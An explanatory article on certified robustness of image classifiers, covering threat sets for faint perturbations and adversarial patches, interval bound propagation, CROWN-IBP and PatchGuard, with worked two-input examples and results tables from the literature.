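# Certified robustness to test-time triggers: bound propagation, CROWN-IBP, PatchGuard and the limits of their guarantees

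## What does a certificate against test-time evasion guarantee?

In certified robustness, a branch of machine-learning security, researchers prove that tampering with a classifier's input cannot change its answer as long as the tampering stays within stated limits. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which can be easily fooled by small, deliberate changes to a picture. Earlier defences were heuristic. Researchers showed that they stopped the known attacks, but better attacks often defeated them later. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives defensive distillation as an example. A proof holds against every attack within its limits, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but researchers have to specify exactly which changes it covers.

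In such a proof, a classifier is a function $f_\theta$ whose weights $\theta$, the numbers adjusted during training, are fixed. It takes an image $x$, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class, $f_\theta(x)_1, \dots, f_\theta(x)_C$. The prediction is the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, $x$ has 3,072 entries (three colour values per pixel) and the network returns ten scores.

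### Faint perturbations, patches and planted triggers

An evasion attack changes the input at test time to make an already trained model err, without altering the model's weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a well-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For every input value in a photograph, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Then they moved each value by 0.007 in the harmful direction, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The difference is invisible, yet GoogLeNet put the picture in another class. They explained that tiny steps add up. If a unit in the network sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ can move the sum by $\epsilon m n$, and for an image $n$ is very large.

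A patch attack changes few pixels but can change each one by any amount. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised one small image over many photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, so that classifiers would output "toaster" wherever it appeared. They printed it as a sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. The VGG16 network's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Pasting a picture of a real toaster into photographs was much less effective at fooling classifiers.

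Both patterns are triggers, meaning anything added to a test input to change the prediction. The toaster sticker exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, which Brown and colleagues searched for afterwards. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by poisoning the training data, for example by adding images that carry a small yellow square and a false label. The trained model then behaves normally until a test image contains a yellow square. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data.

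*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that some planted triggers work like universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many images, and that a certificate against such perturbations also rules out the equivalent backdoor. The certificate doesn't rule out a backdoor that responds to a feature of the scene or to a physical object, because the change to the image need not be small. Every certificate of this type also takes the trained weights as given, so the guarantee doesn't cover poisoning itself.

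### The guarantee and its threat set

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the guarantee is

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x): \qquad \arg\max_i \, f_\theta(x')_i = y .$$

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the guarantee in almost the same symbols. $S(x)$ is the threat set, the altered images the attacker can choose from, and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. The guarantee means that the network returns the correct label for every image in the set.

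The formula concerns one input, so each photograph needs its own certificate. It also concerns one model, since $\theta$ appears in it. If the owner retrains the network, even slightly, the old certificates no longer apply. The proof covers only images in $S(x)$, not those just outside it. The formula doesn't restrict what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even if they have the weights, the code and a full description of the defence.

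The researcher knows the label $y$ for each test image, but nobody knows it when the classifier is in use. One can still prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set, which is how *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the problem. Under that definition, a network passes even if it gives the same wrong label throughout the set.

Researchers on bound propagation mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ ball (read "L-infinity ball") of radius $\epsilon$ as their threat set. It lets the attacker change every value in the image, each by at most $\epsilon$:

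$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a brightness of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Researchers on patches let the attacker pick one square region anywhere in the image, even on top of the object, and fill it with whatever they like. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, write this set as

$$S(x) = \{(1-p)\odot x + p \odot x''\},$$

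where $p$ is a mask with ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere, $x''$ is the content of the patch, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The defender fixes an upper limit on the size of the square in advance. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used squares of 1 to 3% of the pixels.

In practice neither set contains the other, because a patch can turn a black pixel white, far beyond 8/255, while a faint perturbation can change every pixel at once. Both sets are too large to check one image at a time. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 2/255$, each of the 3,072 values can take up to five levels, giving roughly $10^{2147}$ images. A 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions, with more than $10^{180}$ fillings in each.

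Choosing the set also means judging which changes should leave the label the same. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the example of a handwritten 1, where adding a horizontal line at the top alters the image only slightly but should change the label. If the set includes that change, a certificate would guarantee that the network still labels the altered digit a 1, which is wrong.

### What follows when no certificate comes out

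A verifier, the algorithm that looks for the proof, usually works with margins. A margin is the score of the true class minus the score of another class. If every margin stays above zero throughout $S(x)$, the true class always has the highest score and the formula holds. Finding the smallest value of a margin is hard. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the exact problem as NP-complete, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a provable lower bound on the minimum instead. If the true minimum is 0.3, a method that computes a bound of 0.2 certifies the image, while a looser method that computes −0.1 fails to certify it, even though the network is the same in both cases.

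Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every input it declares robust is robust, and complete if it declares every robust input robust. A certificate requires soundness but not completeness. The usual proofs establish soundness for exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can break it in a deployed system. The crude method above is sound but incomplete. A procedure that runs an attack and declares the image robust if the attack finds nothing is complete, because it never rejects a robust image. But it is unsound. Zhang and colleagues point out that a failed attack does not prove robustness, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

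Given enough time, a complete and sound method either proves that the network is robust on an image or finds an altered image that fools it. An incomplete method may instead return "unknown", so failure to certify an image is not evidence that an attack exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the term "false negatives" for robust inputs that a loose verifier rejects. They are common enough to matter. *Certified Training* (2022) reports rechecking a published network, trained with Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP method, with a more precise verifier. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, the certified share rose from 54.0% to 58.2%, while 59.6% of the images withstood attack. Part of that rise may come from differences in the network files, because the clean accuracy of the published networks did not match the original paper.

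Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The best known attack fools it on 140 of those 900, so its accuracy under attack is 76%. A sound verifier certifies 700 images, so its certified accuracy is 70%. (Papers on bound propagation often report the verified error instead, here 30%, and papers on patch defenses call certified accuracy "provable robust accuracy".) The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every alteration in the threat set, and it must lie between 70% and 76%. It is unknown whether the network is robust on the 60 images that make up the gap. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter verifier could raise the lower one. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) likewise uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound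 on the accuracy that complete verification could certify.

In practice, the gap ranges from almost none to almost total. The table combines results from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods, with one from *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), which presented the first certified defence against patches. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

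| Training method and threat set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images (PGD), MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| Interval bound propagation, MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP (mixes attacks and interval bounds), CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | Mao and colleagues |
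| Interval bound propagation, MNIST, 2-by-2 patch | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% | *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* |

The network in the first row may be robust despite its certified accuracy of zero. It withstood a strong attack on nearly every image, but the verifier could not finish. The zero is also extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. The network's true robust accuracy could be close to 99% or far below it. In the second row, the two figures differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

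CROWN-IBP and PatchGuard give deterministic certificates. Randomized smoothing instead classifies by a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

### The correct label, or an alert

Against patches, researchers work with two versions of the guarantee, for which *CrossCert* (2024) supplies formal definitions. Write $D$ for the defended model, meaning the network together with whatever checks surround it. Certified recovery is the guarantee as it stands above: $D(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in the threat set. Certified detection allows the model a way out:

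$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x): \qquad D(x') \in \{y, \text{alert}\}.$$

Under certified detection, an attacker cannot make the model mislabel a certified image without triggering an alert. The attacker may still be able to trigger alerts at will, so someone has to be available to respond. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, consider a self-driving car that returns control to the driver. For a system with no such fallback, an alert may be nearly as bad as an error.

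Recovery is the stronger property, since a model that always returns the correct label also satisfies the detection formula. But recovery is sometimes impossible. *PatchCensor* (2021) gives the example of a patch that covers the part of the image needed to recognise the object, where no method can restore what is hidden. A model that raises an alert on every image satisfies the detection formula but is useless, so a certified detection rate means little without the clean accuracy beside it. Nor can it be meaningfully ranked against a recovery rate, because the two measure different properties.

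### Bounding neurons and masking features

PatchGuard's proofs have little in common with those of CROWN-IBP and other bound-propagation methods, though they are often listed together because they all yield certificates. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the lowest and highest value each pixel may take and computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, ending with bounds on the class scores. CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from IBP, then bounds the final margins more tightly by enclosing the nonlinear units between straight lines.

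PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses a network in which each local feature depends on only a small part of the image, its receptive field. A patch can therefore affect only a limited number of features, whatever its content. The defence masks the most suspicious cluster of features before adding up the rest. Its proof uses upper and lower bounds on sums over the final grid of features, checked for every position the patch could take, rather than bounds propagated through the layers.

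This difference determines which threat sets each method can handle. A faint perturbation over the whole image reaches every feature, however small the receptive fields are, so PatchGuard's limit on the number of corrupted features gives no protection against it. IBP can handle both faint perturbations and patches, because each can be described as a range of values for every pixel once the patch's location is fixed. However, *PatchCleanser* (2021) says that the IBP defence against patches takes a lot of computation to train and cannot scale to large models and high-resolution images.

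## How does interval bound propagation produce a certificate?

IBP applies interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, to a neural network. Ramon Moore published a textbook on this arithmetic, *Interval Analysis*, in 1966, long before it was applied to neural networks. IBP gives looser bounds than most other verifiers, but according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), it is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training certifiable networks.

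For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the pixels' starting intervals form a box. IBP computes a new box after each layer until it reaches the margins, whose lower ends must all be above zero for a certificate.

### From pixels to margins

Many image classifiers alternate affine layers with ReLUs. An affine layer, such as a convolution, computes $z = Wh + b$, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs $h$ plus a constant. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero.

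For the affine layer, it is easiest to describe the incoming box by its centre $\mu$ and its half-width $r$, so that input $j$ lies between $\mu_j - r_j$ and $\mu_j + r_j$. The outgoing box has centre and half-width

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with all its minus signs removed. To see why, suppose the attacker shifts input $j$ by $d_j$, with $|d_j| \le r_j$. Output $i$ then moves by $\sum_j W_{ij} d_j$, which is at most $\sum_j |W_{ij}| r_j$ in size. The attacker achieves this maximum by raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. So for a single neuron the bound is exact, provided that its inputs really can move independently.

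ReLU is simpler. It never decreases as its input grows, so the lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input gives the highest:

$$[l, u] \;\mapsto\; [\max(0, l), \max(0, u)] .$$

The same rule works for any other increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid.

Each step is sound, meaning that the new box contains every value the layer can produce from the old one. The first box contains every image in the threat set, so the second contains everything the first layer can produce from those images, and so on to the margins. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, likewise requires the bound at each node to follow from the bounds at its parents and the rule for that operation.

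An ordinary forward pass multiplies by one matrix per affine layer, while IBP multiplies by two, $W$ and $|W|$. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Using the lower and upper bounds directly would take four multiplications per affine layer, so they convert the bounds to centres and half-widths for affine layers and back again for ReLUs.

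The last layer needs more care. It produces the class scores, $f = Wh + b$, and one could bound each score and then subtract the highest possible score of a wrong class from the lowest possible score of the true class. But the same hidden values $h$ feed both scores, and they may be unable to push the two scores to those extremes at once. It is better to subtract first. The margin between the true class $y$ and another class $j$ is

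$$f_y - f_j = (W_y - W_j)\,h + (b_y - b_j),$$

where $W_y$ is the row of $W$ for class $y$. This is itself an affine function of $h$, so a new final layer can produce all the margins directly. Zhang and colleagues write the subtractions as a matrix $C$ and merge it into the last weight matrix. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, merging gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for networks of limited capacity.

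### A network with two inputs

Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons and one margin:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_i = \max(0, z_i), \quad m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5 .$$

The unaltered input is $(1, 0.5)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, so $x_1$ lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$ and $x_2$ in $[0, 1]$. Without an attack, $z = (1.5, 0.5)$, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, and the margin is $1.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$.

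IBP starts from the centre $(1, 0.5)$ and the half-width $(0.5, 0.5)$. The centre passes through the weights to become $(1.5, 0.5)$. Each half-width becomes $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, since removing the minus sign makes both rows of the matrix the same. This puts $z_1$ in $[0.5, 2.5]$ and $z_2$ in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. The ReLU changes only the lower end of the second interval, from $-0.5$ to 0. The lowest margin the intervals allow combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$:

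$$m \ge 0.5 - 1.5 + 0.5 = -0.5 .$$

The bound is negative, so IBP doesn't certify the input.

| Quantity | Unaltered input | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1.5 | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| $z_2$ | 0.5 | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| $h_1$ | 1.5 | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] |
| $m$ | 1.5 | [−0.5, 3] | [0.5, 2.5] |

Yet the network is robust, because the margin never falls below 0.5. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, both neurons pass their inputs on and $m = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) + 0.5 = 2x_2 + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5. When $x_1 < x_2$, the second neuron outputs zero and $m = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$, which is above 1.5.

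The formula for $m$ subtracts one class score from the other before bounding the result. Suppose the scores were $2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5$ for the true class and $h_1 + 2h_2$ for the other. Bounding them separately gives at least 1.5 for the true class and at most 5.5 for the other, so the margin's lower bound would be $-4$ instead of $-0.5$.

### The dependency problem

Every interval in the table is exact except in the last row. The lowest value of $h_1$ occurs only at the input $(0.5, 0)$ and the highest value of $h_2$ only at $(1.5, 0)$. The attacker cannot set $x_1$ to both 0.5 and 1.5, but IBP reduces the hidden layer to two separate ranges, so its calculation does not rule out this combination.

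Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it were a different number, which is called the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates it with $x - x$. The answer is always 0, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 1]$.

In the small network, IBP's bound is loose because of $x_1$. While both neurons are active, raising $x_1$ raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, so the effects cancel in the margin. IBP instead adds them, 0.5 for each neuron, which accounts for the whole difference between the true minimum of 0.5 and the bound of $-0.5$. IBP makes no such error for $x_2$, which pushes $h_1$ and $h_2$ in opposite directions, so its effects on the margin do add up. For a smaller attack radius $\epsilon$, the same calculation gives a bound of $1.5 - 4\epsilon$ against a true minimum of $1.5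 - 2\epsilon$. So the network is robust for every $\epsilon$ below 0.75, but IBP can prove it only below 0.375.

The size of the error depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself. Baader and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function, where the intervals are exact for one and too wide for the other. The same is possible here. For non-negative inputs, the margin above equals $x_2 + \min(x_1, x_2) + 0.5$, and a network can compute it as

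$$a = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad b = \max(0, x_2 - a), \quad m = x_2 + b + 0.5 .$$

IBP now puts $a$ in $[0, 0.5]$ and $x_2 - a$ in $[-0.5, 1]$. The second ReLU removes the impossible negative part, leaving $b$ in $[0, 1]$ and $m$ in $[0.5, 2.5]$, which is exactly its true range. IBP certifies this version of the network.

### How the error grows with width and depth

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures the error by tightness, the width of the smallest correct interval divided by the width of IBP's interval. Tightness is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP is very loose. The paper starts with networks that have no ReLUs, where both widths have simple formulas. For two layers and an input box of half-width $r$, the smallest correct half-width is $|W_2 W_1|\,r$, while IBP computes $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$. IBP's interval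 can be wider because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

In a wide network with random weights, most of the terms should cancel, because each input reaches each output through $n$ hidden neurons whose contributions have random signs. The sum of these contributions typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$, but the sum of their absolute values grows like $n$, so tightness falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 500 hidden neurons, tightness is about 0.056, which makes IBP's interval about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues' bound for six layers, with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, is $0.056^3$, or less than 0.0002. They found the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks.

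These results describe networks before training, and ordinary training doesn't make the intervals usable. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images at $\epsilon = 2/255$. The same architecture reached 0.80 when they used the IBP bounds in the training loss. Both figures are for very small perturbations around each image.

Requiring tight bounds restricts the network. A two-layer network without ReLUs is exact under IBP only if, for each input and output, all nonzero paths between them have the same sign. If the combined matrix $W_2 W_1$ is $d \times d$ and no weight is zero, this condition leaves only $2d - 1$ of the matrix's $d^2$ signs free. For $d = 10$, that is 19 out of 100.

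The intervals also grow in absolute terms. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated how much wider the average interval becomes from one layer to the next in an untrained ReLU network. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of drawing the starting weights, the factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. In one layer of their experiments $n$ was 32,768, so the intervals became 45 times wider. Shi and colleagues chose smaller starting weights that bring the factor down to 1. This prevents the rapid growth but doesn't reduce the dependency problem, because smaller weights shrink the true ranges along with the bounds. Mao and colleagues show that the scale of the weights doesn't affect tightness.

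### What intervals can and cannot prove

Since the same function can have tight or loose intervals, one can ask whether a network with tight ones always exists. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that it does, up to an arbitrarily small error. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and let $\delta$ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network for which, on every box $B$ in that set, the IBP interval $n^\sharp(B)$ satisfies

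$$[l + \delta,\, u - \delta] \;\subseteq\; n^\sharp(B) \;\subseteq\; [l - \delta,\, u + \delta],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$. Their proof cuts $f$ horizontally into thin slices and builds a subnetwork for each slice out of small bumps placed on a grid. Clipping keeps each subnetwork's interval within the height of its slice, and only four slices, near the two ends of the true range, can contribute to the error.

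So a network can be both accurate and certifiable with intervals, but the theorem proves only that such a network exists. The number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules out the construction for images. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the result to other activation functions and proved that no efficient construction exists.

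*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line: $-2$ and $2$, which belong to one class, and $0$, which belongs to the other. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust around each point at every radius below 1. The paper proves that IBP cannot verify this for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. A network that is robust at all these radii must switch sign at exactly $-1$ and $1$, so its output is zero at both points. The paper shows that whenever a network has the same output at two points, some smaller interval strictly between them has an IBP range containing that output. Some interval inside $(-1, 1)$ therefore has an IBP range that includes zero, so the proof fails at any radius around $0$ large enough to cover that interval.

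The two theorems are compatible because the negative one applies only when IBP must verify the network at every radius up to the point where the regions touch. At a fixed radius of 0.9, the function $1 - |x|$ has the correct sign around all three points, with at least 0.1 to spare. By the positive theorem with $\delta = 0.05$, there is therefore a network that IBP can verify at that radius. Mirman and colleagues use their result to explain the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy above 95%. The theorem does not seem to fully support this explanation, since researchers measure certified accuracy at one fixed $\epsilon$, and the regions around the images need not be close to touching at that radius.

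Their theorem on networks with a single hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the network must output their alternating labels of $-1$ and $1$ exactly. For any radius $\alpha$ up to 1, IBP cannot verify any one-hidden-layer network on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of these points. At a radius of 0.5, IBP fails with just nine points, even though a robust one-hidden-layer network always exists.

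IBP can give exact intervals on every box only for some functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that a ReLU network can achieve this for any piecewise-linear function of one input that never switches between rising and falling. Earlier work had already shown that it is impossible for $|x|$, which does switch. With two inputs, even $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is impossible, and this holds for every method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region, including the straight-line bounds used by CROWN-IBP. The rewritten network above, which relies on a minimum, illustrates the difficulty. Its interval is exact on the original box, but if $x_2$ starts at 0.5 instead of 0, IBP gives a lower bound of 1.0 when the true minimum is 1.5.

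## How do linear bounds and CROWN-IBP give tighter certificates?

IBP fails on the two-input network because it ignores that $x_1$ feeds both hidden neurons. A linear bound accounts for this shared input. The verifier computes a linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the threat set, and only then finds its minimum over that set. If an input raises two neurons whose effects on the margin cancel, those effects also cancel in the linear function, at least in part.

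Several verifiers work this way, including Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN, all published in 2018 or 2019. CROWN-IBP is a variant of CROWN that needs less computation, and Zhang and colleagues designed it for use during training.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, and its output is $h = \max(0, z)$. If $l \ge 0$, the output is $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it is 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable and needs no approximation, because it is linear over the whole threat set.

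A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, and linear relaxation encloses it between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The graph only bends upwards, so it cannot rise above this line between them. The lower line, $\alpha z$, goes through the origin. It never exceeds the ReLU because it is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative.

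The lower line is valid for every $z$, but the upper line is valid only between $l$ and $u$, so the verifier needs correct bounds on each unstable neuron before it can draw the upper line. Wider bounds also increase the maximum gap between the upper line and the ReLU. This maximum occurs at $z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line's value is $-ul/(u-l)$. It is 0.375 for the interval $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and 3.75 for $[-5, 15]$.

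The slope $\alpha$ is a free choice. CROWN sets it to 1 when $u > |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. The area changes linearly with $\alpha$, so one of the two extremes is always best. Similar pairs of lines can bound other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

### The backward pass

The calculation works backwards from the output to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, and the verifier replaces each unstable neuron in this sum with one of its lines. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative, because the margin is lowest when the amount subtracted is highest.

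The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the values $z$ entering that layer. Those values are themselves weighted sums of the neurons one layer further back, so the verifier substitutes them, adds up the coefficients for each neuron, and chooses lines again by the sign of each total. After the first layer, only the input is left:

$$m(x) \;\ge\; A x + c, \qquad A = W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)} .$$

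Here $W^{(L)}$ is the row of final weights that produces the margin, each $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the chosen lines, and $c$ collects the constants. Zhang and colleagues warn against confusing this with backpropagation, the similar-looking method for computing gradients in training.

Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy. Each input with a positive coefficient goes to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball around an image $x_0$, this gives

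$$m \;\ge\; A x_0 - \epsilon \sum_j |A_j| + c .$$

Linear bound propagation takes absolute values only in this last step, after multiplying all the matrices, whereas IBP takes them at every layer. If every neuron is stable, the linear bound is exact.

In the two-input network, $z_1$ lies in $[0.5, 2.5]$, so the first neuron is stable and $h_1 = z_1$. The second is unstable, with $z_2$ in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. Since the margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$, $h_2$ has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line:

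$$h_2 \le \frac{1.5\,(z_2 + 0.5)}{2} = 0.75\,z_2 + 0.375 .$$

Substituting this, and then $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, gives

$$m \;\ge\; z_1 - 0.75\,z_2 + 0.125 \;=\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 + 0.125 .$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$, where the bound is 0.25. This certifies the input, although IBP's bound was $-0.5$. Most of the effect of $x_1$ has cancelled, leaving a coefficient of 0.25. The true minimum is 0.5, at the same point. The bound is 0.25 too low because the upper line for $h_2$ gives 0.75 there, while $h_2$ is 0.5.

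The improvement depends on the radius $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ up to 0.25, both neurons are stable and the linear bound equals the true minimum, $1.5 - 2\epsilon$. For larger $\epsilon$, the linear bound is $1.75 - 3\epsilon$. It stays positive up to about $\epsilon = 0.583$, compared with 0.375 for the IBP bound and 0.75 for the true minimum.

### What CROWN-IBP takes from intervals

The backward pass needs the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. CROWN computes them with more backward passes, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output. CROWN-IBP gets them from a single run of IBP and runs a backward pass only for the final margins.

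This makes a large difference to the cost. Take a network with $L$ layers, $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $n_L$ classes. An ordinary forward pass takes time of order $L n^2$. Zhang and colleagues give these orders for the two bounds:

$$\text{CROWN: } L n^2 (L n + n_L), \qquad \text{CROWN-IBP: } L n^2\, n_L .$$

Dividing by $Ln^2$ gives the compute in forward passes. With six layers, 1,000 neurons per layer and ten classes, CROWN takes the equivalent of around 6,000 forward passes and CROWN-IBP around ten, ignoring constant factors. The advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, because CROWN-IBP needs a separate margin for each wrong class.

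The slower method is often fast enough for checking one image, but training needs new bounds for every image each time the weights change. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 passes through the data. They also compared CROWN-IBP with the convex adversarial polytope, an earlier linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter (2018). On a small four-layer MNIST network, the older method took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory, even with random projections to speed it up.

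Part of the saving comes from using operations that graphics processors run efficiently. Computing linear bounds for a hidden convolutional layer means multiplying the matrices of two convolutions, and graphics processors have no efficient operation for that. CROWN-IBP starts from the final layer, which is small and fully connected, and passes the few rows of its weight matrix back through each convolution with a standard operation called a transposed convolution.

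CROWN-IBP's intermediate bounds are looser than CROWN's, except in a network with one hidden layer. IBP is exact on the first layer, so a backward pass would return the same $l$ and $u$, and both methods give the bound of 0.25 above.

CROWN and CROWN-IBP can give different bounds once there is a second hidden layer. Suppose $m$ is passed through another ReLU and the new margin is $M = 2.55 - \max(0, m)$. IBP bounds $m$ to $[-0.5, 3]$, which includes negative values, so it cannot show that the new neuron is stable. CROWN runs the backward pass for $m$ in both directions. For the upper bound it uses the lower line of $h_2$, with slope 1, and gets $m \le 2x_2 + 0.5 \le 2.5$. Its interval for $m$ is $[0.25, 2.5]$, so the new neuron is stable and $M$ is at least 0.05. CROWN-IBP uses the IBP interval, so its upper line for the new ReLU runs from $m = -0.5$ to $m = 3$ and gives about 2.57 when $m$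 is 2.5. Its lower bound on $M$ is therefore about $-0.02$, and the certificate fails.

In deeper networks, IBP's widening intervals have this effect on many neurons at once.

### Why linear bounds are sometimes looser than intervals

One might expect a linear bound always to beat IBP, but the rewritten version of the small network is a counterexample. It computes the same margin as

$$a = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad b = \max(0, x_2 - a), \quad m = x_2 + b + 0.5 ,$$

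and IBP's lower bound for it was exact, at 0.5. CROWN does worse. The neuron $b$ is unstable and has a positive coefficient, so it gets its lower line. Its upper end is larger than its lower end in absolute value, so CROWN picks slope 1, which gives $b \ge x_2 - a$. Now $a$ has a negative coefficient and gets its upper line, $0.25(x_2 - x_1) + 0.375$. The result is $m \ge 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 + 0.125$, the same function as before, with a minimum of 0.25.

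The error comes from the line for $b$. At the input $(0.5, 0)$, it allows $b$ to be $-0.25$, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. IBP keeps the lower limit of zero. A line with slope 1 tracks how $b$ depends on the input but loses that limit, and here the resulting bound is worse.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale. They trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and verified the same weights with three methods. The figures are verified errors, so lower is better.

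| Data and radius | Convex adversarial polytope | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 8.90% | 7.05% | 5.83% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 45.37% | 24.17% | 7.37% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 97.77% | 65.26% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 99.98% | 99.57% | 16.76% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 62.94% | 60.83% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 91.44% | 82.68% | 73.34% |

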